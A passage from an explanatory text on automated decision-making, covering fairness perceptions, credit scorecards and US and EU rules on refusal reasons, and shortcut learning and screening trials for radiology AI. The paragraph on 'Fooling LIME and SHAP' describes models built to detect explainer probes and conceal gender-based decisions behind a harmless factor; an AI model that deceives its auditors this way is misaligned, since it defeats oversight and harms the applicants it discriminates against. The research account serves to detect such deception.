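A right of appeal raised the rating of a bad outcome by 22 points. When the software used race, the rating of a good outcome fell by 67 points, and a right of appeal restored only about 10 of them. These comparisons are between different groups of respondents, none of which was a representative sample of the public. A "good" outcome meant one that was good for the person described, even if an unsuitable applicant got the job, so the ratings don't show how much people value accuracy.

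*Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022), a companion study of government decisions, did vary accuracy, telling respondents how often decisions on matters such as parole and medical benefits were wrong. Each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10.8 points when software decided and by 14.8 when people did. Software overseen by a professional had an average rating of 8.9, compared with −26.4 for software with no oversight or public notice and −8.7 for human decisions. In the surveys about companies, however, decisions with human oversight were rated no higher than those where people were simply told that a computer had decided. Human oversight may therefore reassure people about government decisions such as parole but do little to reassure them about decisions by a company such as an insurer.

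Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, looked at reasons. They showed 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the population on age, gender and education, three decisions by public authorities. One concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, one a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and one a student applying for a master's degree. Half the participants learned that an official had decided and half that the process was fully automated. Each participant also saw one of five kinds of explanation, which in the daycare case were:

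- no reason at all
- a statement that the office had followed the applicable regulations
- the general rule for allocating places
- the rule, and the fact that the centres she chose were full
- the rule, and the fact that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away

Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones with every kind of explanation. The gap was more than 0.47 points on a seven-point scale when the letter gave no reason or only a general one. It shrank to 0.17 when the letter explained what had decided the person's own case, and to 0.21 when it described what would have changed the result. Individual reasons made both kinds of decision seem fairer but helped the automated ones more. The remaining gap was still statistically significant for the mother, but no longer for the asylum seeker or the student.

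### Hollow reasons

The statement about applicable regulations gave people no information, since public offices must always follow the regulations. It still raised fairness ratings by about 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones, compared with giving no reason. When an official decided on the student's application, participants even gave higher fairness ratings when the reason was this statement than when it was the actual admission rule. Henning and Langenbach suggest the rule's length may have put people off.

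Participants couldn't check the individual reasons either. Henning and Langenbach wrote the letters themselves, without a real program behind them, so a specific but false reason would presumably have worked just as well. An authority that wanted only to be trusted could improve its letters without changing its program. Yao warns of explanations that become "display rather than accountability", and MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a process is legitimate, although an institution may still learn of a real fault from low ones.

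People can catch a hollow reason by testing it. Stewart proposes a right to put altered facts into a system and see whether the decision changes, which doesn't require revealing how the system works. The mother could add the more distant daycare centres to her application and run it again. If the system still refused her, she would know the office had given her a false reason and would have evidence for an appeal. If it offered her a place, the reason would probably be true, but she might still have grounds to argue that the office should not use that rule.

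## Credit scoring: prediction without an explanation

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Over the same period, most of them came to rely on scorecards to make the decision. The people who built the scorecards knew which facts predicted repayment, but often didn't know why. A lender can therefore give a refused applicant a true reason that doesn't explain why the applicant is less likely to repay.

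### From loan officers to scorecards

According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), loan officers often treated each criterion as a requirement. An officer might refuse someone with too much debt for her income without looking at the rest of her application. A scorecard lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another.

In 1941 David Durand of the National Bureau of Economic Research published the first known statistical comparison of good and bad loans. Rona-Tas recounts in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* that banks took little interest, partly because the calculations were laborious before computers. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California. They wrote to 50 of the country's largest lenders offering to explain credit scoring, and one replied.

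That lender was a finance company called American Investment, which began using the first commercial scorecards in 1958. They were printed cards for clerks in small towns who had no calculators. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) reports that Fair Isaac chose a type of model that needed only addition, because the clerks could add up a column of numbers but would have struggled to multiply.

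Fair Isaac built each scorecard from one lender's files. Its analysts photographed handwritten records in branch offices, and women working at home turned them into numerical codes for a few cents an application. The analysts also had to decide what counted as a bad loan, which could be one missed payment, two in a year, or three months without paying. Since each scorecard described a single lender's customers, the same person could be a good risk at one company and a poor one at another.

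Large retail chains adopted credit scoring in the 1960s. Banks were slower, and in 1974 an industry representative told Congress that scoring would freeze lending criteria and make loans seem almost compulsory. Marron's *Lending by numbers* reports that 82% of banks used scoring by 1990. By then lenders could also buy general-purpose scores based on credit bureau records. The best known is Fair Isaac's FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850.

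### Points, a cutoff and reasons

A scorecard starts from past loans whose results the lender knows. Suppose that among customers who had lived at the same address for more than five years, 24 repaid for each one who defaulted. Among those who had moved in the past two years, only 6 repaid for each defaulter. Builders usually convert such odds into points with a logarithm, for example by giving 20 points for each doubling of the odds. Taken alone, a long stay at one address would then be worth

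20 × log₂(24/6) = 40 points

more than a short one. The logarithm turns multiplying odds into adding points, which is all the clerk has to do.

People who stay at one address may also pay on time more often. If the card gave full points for both, it would count part of that advantage twice. The builder therefore uses a statistical method such as logistic regression to estimate all the weights together, and the 40 points might fall to 30. The Federal Reserve Board reports that a finished model typically uses eight to fifteen characteristics. By a traditional rule of thumb, the builder needs at least 1,500 bad loans to estimate the model. The builder then tests it on loans that were not used to fit it.

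This invented card has only four characteristics:

| Characteristic | Low points | Middle points | High points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | Under 2 years: 10 | 2 to 5 years: 20 | Over 5 years: 40 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Over 90%: 0 | 50% to 90%: 25 | Under 50%: 50 |
| Late payments in the past two years | Two or more: 0 | One: 30 | None: 60 |
| Age of car | Over 10 years: 10 | 5 to 10 years: 20 | Under 5 years: 30 |

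The lender's managers set the cutoff at 120, based on how much risk they will accept. An applicant called Ruth moved house last year (10 points), uses 70% of her credit limit (25), has never paid late (60) and drives a 12-year-old car (10). Her total is 105, so the lender refuses her.

The lender must now turn the lost points into reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, explains how in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. It may instead use the average for all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short.

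| Characteristic | Ruth's points | Average just above the cutoff | Ruth's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ruth's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 10 | 26 | 16 | 28 | 18 |
| Credit in use | 25 | 30 | 5 | 42 | 17 |
| Late payments | 60 | 45 | None | 50 | None |
| Age of car | 10 | 22 | 12 | 24 | 14 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the comparison with people just above the cutoff produces "length of residence" and "age of automobile". The comparison with all applicants produces "length of residence" and the share of credit in use. Both letters would accurately describe the same refusal, but only the second mentions Ruth's quickest remedy, which is to pay down her debts until she uses less than half her limit. That would raise her score by 25 points to 130.

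### Did scores predict better than loan officers?

Credit scores separate good borrowers from bad ones. In Fair Isaac figures published by the Federal Reserve Board, about 40% of new accounts went seriously wrong when the borrower's FICO score was below 520, compared with less than 1% when it was 760 or more. These figures don't show that loan officers would have done worse with the same applicants.

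Rona-Tas found surprisingly little direct evidence that credit scoring predicted better than human judgment. Supporters of scoring relied on general research comparing experts with formulas, but only 5 of the 136 studies in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues dealt with economic matters. The formula did better in four of those five, but its advantage was more than marginal in only two. In a 1979 article that supporters often cite as proof, Chandler and Coffman conceded that nobody had reported a study comparing how well the two methods predicted creditworthiness. Fair Isaac itself produced most of the research that did exist. Marron quotes one of its representatives, who put the advantage of scoring at 20% to 30%.

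A few studies found that loans officers approved despite a failing score tended to turn out badly. Rona-Tas points out that such studies leave out cases where officers refused applicants with passing scores. The studies also compare the overruled cases with the average loan, when a fairer comparison would be with loans to people who had barely passed.

Lenders couldn't fully make up for missing repayment records by lending to everyone for a few months, because people who apply when nobody is checking differ from people who expect to be checked.

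Even the choice of statistical method affects who gets a loan. Rona-Tas ran three standard methods on the same British data, and they gave the same prediction for only 63% of borrowers. About a fifth of those shared predictions were wrong. For 38% of borrowers, whether the prediction was right depended on the method used.

Scorecards probably predicted repayment at least as well as most loan officers, given how well formulas have done in other fields. Lenders adopted them without much direct proof of this, but had other reasons to want them. Scoring was fast and cheap, gave managers more control over their staff, left a record that a lender could show in court, and let lenders treat millions of small loans consistently.

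Banks want profit, but most scorecards predict default, partly for moral reasons. About two in five US credit card holders pay their full balance every month, and Rona-Tas describes them as free riders whom other customers subsidise. Refusing them credit for paying promptly would cause an outcry. Most banks also couldn't measure the profit on each account, so they used default.

### Capon's objection

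Noel Capon, a business professor at Columbia University, was an early critic of credit scoring. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), he argued that a points system may be objective and still discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. In 1982 he attacked what he called "brute-force empiricism", the practice of using any fact that predicts repayment. According to Marron, Capon wanted lenders to use only variables that help explain repayment, and thought that judging people on correlations alone went against individual responsibility and due process.

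The legal scholar Jeff Sovern recalls a 1982 article about a scoring system that used the first letter of an applicant's last name. Nobody would think that honesty depends on the first letter of a person's name. An applicant also can't improve the part of her score based on her initial by handling money differently.

Bill Fair had argued the opposite to Congress in 1979, saying that lenders should be free to use any variable that improved prediction, including race, ethnicity, sex and religion, because more accurate scores would make loans cheaper. A less extreme version of this argument doesn't require the use of prohibited variables. A lender needs to know how likely an applicant is to repay, and it can estimate that from a stable correlation even if no one can explain the correlation.

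Capon's rule would be hard to apply, because people can invent an explanation for almost anything. An old car may suggest that its owner is short of money or careful with it. Loan officers had long treated time at one address as a sign of stability, but that doesn't mean it causes people to repay. As Selbst and Barocas argued about machine learning, intuition is a poor test of whether the basis for a decision is sound.

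The surname example shows why prediction isn't enough either. The link between an initial and repayment could be an accident of one lender's files, which would make it an unreliable basis. Testing the card on new loans would probably expose this. But some initials are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so the letter might predict repayment because it stands in for national origin. That link could pass every statistical test and still bring a forbidden basis into the decision. If the lender could rule out both possibilities, the letter would be an unfamiliar basis, but an applicant still couldn't reasonably change it to improve her chances.

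### What lenders may count

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, at first mainly to stop lenders discriminating against women. It now bars discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Act conflicts with Fair's argument that a lender should be able to use anything that predicts.

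The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which includes a standard for an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), in the Federal Reserve's version of the regulation, sets four conditions:

- The data must come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
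- The lender must have a legitimate business purpose, such as reducing bad debts.
- The builder must use accepted statistical methods to develop and validate the system.
- The lender must periodically validate it again and adjust it if it stops predicting well.

None of the four requires anyone to explain why a factor predicts repayment. They require good statistics, which is roughly what Capon thought insufficient.

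The standard is much narrower than its name suggests. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that it has no practical effect unless a lender scores applicants' age. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender whose system meets the standard may score age directly, as long as the system treats people aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. A system that fails is still legal, but the regulation classes it as "judgmental", which means age can count only as part of an assessment of the individual's circumstances. Rona-Tas therefore overstates the standard's effect in saying it makes lenders "litigation-proof". Until July 2026, a statistically sound scorecard could still violate the regulation's discrimination rules under the effects test.

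The effects test came from employment law, and Regulation B had included it since 1977. It meant that a neutral factor could be unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the factor by showing that it served a legitimate business need that couldn't reasonably be met as well in a less harmful way. Suppose that one ethnic group moves house more often than others, so more of its members lose points for a short time at their address. If another scorecard predicted default equally well without that factor and refused fewer of them, the lender would have had a strong reason to switch. Such alternatives may be common, since many models can predict equally well overall but treat individuals differently.

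The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B on July 21, 2026. Under the new wording, using a neutral factor violates the Act only if the factor works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that ground. It would be hard to challenge a program's use of a surname initial on this basis if the program had learned to use it by itself from old files.

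The CFPB concluded that the Act's text doesn't support liability for effects alone. The National Consumer Law Center disputes this in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It notes that courts and regulators had read the Act the other way for 50 years and that Congress had employment law in mind when it wrote the Act. Claims about effects are still possible under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some state laws for other loans.

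The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers filed a second suit on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center, which issued that press release, is helping to represent these plaintiffs.

### What a refusal notice must contain

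The 2026 rule did not change the adverse action notice requirement. A lender that refuses credit must still give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her how to obtain them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach the passing score.

Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, though the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If a lender first scores an application and then has an officer review it, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. Listing the main factors that lowered the applicant's credit bureau score isn't enough, because those factors explain the score and not the lender's decision.

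The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that she had lived there for too short a time. It must name the true factor even if its connection with repayment isn't clear to her, as with the commentary's example, "age of automobile". Marron, drawing on the credit industry's literature, reports that a refusal must be intuitively comprehensible to the applicant. The commentary requires only that she be able to learn what the lender counted.

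Even such a bare notice is useful. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) sets out the purposes of such notices, drawing on court decisions and a Senate report. Lenders who know they must give reasons are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. If Ruth's letter cites late payments, for example, she will know the lender has the wrong record, since she has never paid late.

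Applicants have weaker rights to contest a score. If a lender considers credit history for similar loans, Regulation B requires it to consider, at an applicant's request, information showing that her history gives a misleading picture of her. The regulation gives her no general right to have a person review the score. The denial letter also doesn't have to tell her how close she came to the cutoff or which change would have got her the loan.

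### Reasons from complex models

Some lenders now use machine-learning models with far more inputs than a printed card, and even the people who build these models may struggle to explain a refusal. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they had to give accurate reasons whatever technology they used, and that complexity did not excuse them. They therefore could not use a model that made it impossible to give those reasons.

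A further circular, which the CFPB (2024) released in September 2023 and formally published the following April, dealt with vague reasons. The regulator's sample form has a checklist of common reasons, and the CFPB warned that ticking the closest one would not comply if the real reason was different. A lender whose model marked someone down for her profession would probably break the rule by citing "insufficient projected income". If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop.

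The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The circulars explained how the regulator read the law but created no duties, so the Act, the regulation and the official commentary still require lenders to give accurate reasons and not just tick the closest box. Lenders have lost the clearest official statement of how those requirements apply to machine learning, and a future regulator or court could be more lenient about how specific the reasons must be.

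### Two European rulings and a Colorado law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts when a machine alone can make decisions that significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

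In February 2025, the court ruled on what explanation people are owed, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh the secret against her right to know.

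From an explanation of this kind, Ruth could learn that she would have got the loan if she had used less than half her credit limit. This is more useful than "length of residence", and she could check it by applying again. But European applicants don't get such an explanation automatically. The woman in the Austrian case had to ask and then go to court, whereas a US lender must offer reasons after every refusal.

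In 2024, Colorado passed a broader AI law that covered lending among other decisions. The original version required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human reviewer where feasible. An amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Can a readable model predict as well?

Lenders could avoid many of these difficulties by using a model that people can read. Tests can show whether such a model is less accurate. In 2018 Fair Isaac, Google and several universities held a competition in which teams had to build a black-box model of credit risk and then explain it. Fair Isaac supplied records of about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes.

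A team from Duke University led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin submitted a readable model instead. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin (2019) describe the work in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* The team had tried everything from simple linear models to deep neural networks and found that their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Its entry grouped related facts into small models and combined their results, so a user could follow a prediction from start to finish.

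This was a single dataset, and it favoured readable models. Experts had already designed its 23 summary measures, such as the share of credit in use, to be informative. A complex model may gain more from raw data, such as thousands of individual bank transactions. Stefan Lessmann and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that several complex ones predicted better than logistic regression, the usual basis for scorecards. But logistic regression isn't the most accurate readable model. The pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues was also readable and predicted slightly better.

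The evidence therefore doesn't show that accuracy always requires a black box, or that it never does. A lender can find out whether it needs one by building both a black box and a readable model on its own data and comparing their accuracy. If the readable model is equally accurate, it is hard to see what the applicant or the lender gains from the black box.

### Are computed reasons true to the model?

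A lender that keeps using a black-box model usually runs a second program to work out the reasons for its decisions. The CFPB cautioned in a footnote to its 2022 circular that these explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders would have to check their accuracy, which might not be possible for some models.

The difficulty arises even in a very small model. On Ruth's card, an old car lowers her score by the same number of points whatever else is in her application. In a more complex model, factors can interact. Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 4% if nothing counts against him. A late payment always adds 6 percentage points. A recent job change or heavy use of credit adds nothing alone, but the two together add 16. An applicant with all three has a risk of 26%, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%.

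A program could measure each factor's effect by adding the factor to a clean record or by removing it from the full application. It could also use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors.

| Factor | Added to a clean record | Removed from the full application | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
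| Recent job change | 0 points | 16 points | 8 points |
| Heavy use of credit | 0 points | 16 points | 8 points |

All the figures are correct. The first method identifies the late payment as the only reason for the refusal, but without it the applicant's risk would still be 20%, and the lender would still refuse him. Removing either of the other two factors would lower his risk to 10%, and he would get the loan. A lender using the first method could send him a letter naming a factor that the model did count, and he could spend two years building a clean payment record and be refused again.

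Someone could also design a model to mislead the explaining program. Many such programs feed a model slightly altered applications and measure how its answers change, but the alterations often produce combinations of facts that no real applicant would have. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that detected these artificial cases. One of them, using German credit data, decided real cases by the applicant's gender and artificial ones by a harmless factor. The explanations often ranked the harmless factor as the most important. An examiner could have caught the model by changing only the gender on a real application and running it again, as long as the model still classified the altered application as real.

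## Radiology: shortcuts in the data and proof by clinical trial

Ruth's lender could name the factors that counted against her because its scorecard had only four. Software that reads X-rays works from tens of thousands of pixels, none of which means anything alone, so even its developers can't list what it relies on. Radiologists have mostly responded by testing whether screening works better when doctors use the software. They learned how to run that test only after an expensive mistake in breast screening.

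### How a shortcut gets into an image model

An X-ray records more than the patient's body. Technicians place a metal letter in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and hospitals use different styles of letter. Scanner makers process brightness differently. Patients too ill to leave the ward get their X-rays from a portable machine. A model can use any of these differences as a shortcut if it is more common in the training images that show disease.

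The X-ray models described below are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of adjustable numbers, called filters, across the picture. Each filter gives a high value wherever the pixels match its pattern. Later layers combine these values into larger patterns, and the last layer uses those patterns to calculate a probability of disease. Training adjusts the filters just as it adjusted the numbers in the triage program.

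Suppose a third of the training X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with one in a hundred from another. If the network has a filter that detects the first hospital's metal letter, it can raise its estimate for all of that hospital's patients and lower it for everyone else, which removes a lot of error. The letter is also easier to detect than pneumonia, because it is bright and always looks the same, while pneumonia is often a faint haze that varies from patient to patient. The error measure doesn't depend on whether the network uses the letter or the lungs to make its estimate.

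### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai had many seriously ill inpatients, and its labels also counted cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

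The team trained a network on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from both hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana, 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The network did best when the test mixed patients from both hospitals, which suggests that it was partly sorting them by hospital.

A model that knows only which hospital each image came from can identify pneumonia images surprisingly well. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others. If one image of each kind is picked at random, there is a 73% chance (0.91 × 0.80) that the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, in which case the model ranks them correctly. In about another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the model has to guess. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or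 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

A network can easily learn which hospital took an X-ray. The team trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal letters helped, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify the hospital without them.

The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut. They built five training sets of equal size, each with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

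| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% at the NIH, 1% at Mount Sinai | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% at the NIH, 0.1% at Mount Sinai | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. On images from Indiana, every network trained on data where pneumonia rates differed between hospitals did worse than the one trained on equal rates. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia images, but the pattern is what we would expect if the networks were relying on which hospital an image came from.

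A hospital can't avoid the problem by training a model only on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners' images only when they inspected them by hand.

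### COVID-19 detectors that worked only at home

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. Many had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their comparison images from another, so a network could separate the two groups by recognizing the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind, training them on 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH.

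The detectors did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did detectors trained on the Spanish images, even though those images all came from one region.

To find out what the detectors were using, the researchers trained another network to redraw COVID-negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. The network changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the metal letters, written annotations and image borders. When the team swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the detectors' estimate for each image shifted toward the diagnosis of the image its new letter came from.

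Like the pneumonia model, these detectors relied on shortcuts, but testing them at another hospital would not have caught every one. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray taken at almost any hospital. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector could use sex to raise its score at both without picking up any more signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their detectors' performance.

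Better data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in four COVID-19 collections. It found them in the one that computer scientists assembled but not in the three that medical professionals curated. One of those three was a source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish images, so a collection without these two shortcuts may still have others.

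### Models that can tell a patient's race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray networks worked almost as well at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell race from such images, although the study did not formally test whether they can. The researchers couldn't work out how the networks identified race. Body-mass index, breast density and recorded diseases all predicted race far less well than the images did. A ninth of the picture was usually enough for the networks to identify race. They even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

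Any program that reads X-rays could therefore use race as a forbidden basis for its answers, but this doesn't show that diagnostic programs do so. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. Their own experiments measured no new disparities and don't show that recognising race caused those errors. The finding may not extend to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound, apparently by relying on other patient characteristics, and did not perform well at other institutions.

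A lender can delete a column for race, but Gichoya and colleagues found nothing comparable to delete from an X-ray. They recommend measuring how well a model works for each race, sex and age group, which can reveal unequal results even if nobody knows the cause.

### Computer-aided detection: approved on the wrong measure

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms. The radiologist read the images first, and the software then marked spots for another look. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, later paid extra for mammograms read with such software, and within a decade most US screening centres were using it.

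Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 on 43 US centres, seven of which had adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared (the specificity) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers caught (the sensitivity) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that. The seven centres found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adopting the software and 4.20 afterwards.

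Supporters could reply that radiologists were still learning to use an early product. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger comparison of about 626,000 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women whether or not they used the software. Those who read some mammograms with it and some without were more likely to miss a cancer when they used it. Neither study was a randomised trial, but together they covered more than a million mammograms and found no clear benefit.

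The FDA had accepted evidence from old mammograms, on which the software marked most of the known cancers, including many that radiologists had overlooked. That evidence measured only the software's performance. Patients would benefit only if radiologists could tell the useful marks from the useless ones.

Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. The software marks 4 of them and also puts a false mark on the images of half the other 995. The radiologist then sees marks on the images of about 500 women, of whom 4 have cancer. The marks can't help her much if she ignores nearly all of them, but if she follows them up, she calls back many healthy women. She may also come to treat an unmarked image as safe and miss the fifth woman's cancer.

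The software failed even though nobody had shown that it used a shortcut or relied on forbidden information. The problem lay in how doctors and the software worked together, so a full explanation of each mark might not have revealed it. Researchers found it by measuring what happened to patients.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

Newer software has had to pass a harder test. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

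*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

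| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms, results that computer-aided detection never matched.

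Interval cancers are a better measure than the number of cancers found, because screening can raise that number by detecting cancers that would never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not much worse, but it did not show that AI prevented interval cancers. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* overstated the result by calling it the first demonstration that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients.

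The rise in sensitivity should also be read with care. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, so it was 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, most of the 76 extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have come to light after the two years, or never.

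Finding dangerous cancers early may save lives, but finding harmless ones leads to needless treatment. Most of the extra cancers found with AI were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes this as a sign of real benefit. Later screening rounds should make this clearer. If the software was finding dangerous cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds.

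MASAI tested one version of one program at four sites in southwest Sweden, and the manufacturer has since updated it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that buys the program today relies partly on a trial of an earlier version.

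### The PRAIM study in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The study, known as PRAIM, involved 119 radiologists and scanners from five makers, so it covered more varied conditions than MASAI. The Berlin company Vara supplied the software, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

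The program labelled 56.7% of examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist using the program judged an examination in the suspicious group to be normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one in 11. Warnings that are right this often are much easier to take seriously than the marks of the older software.

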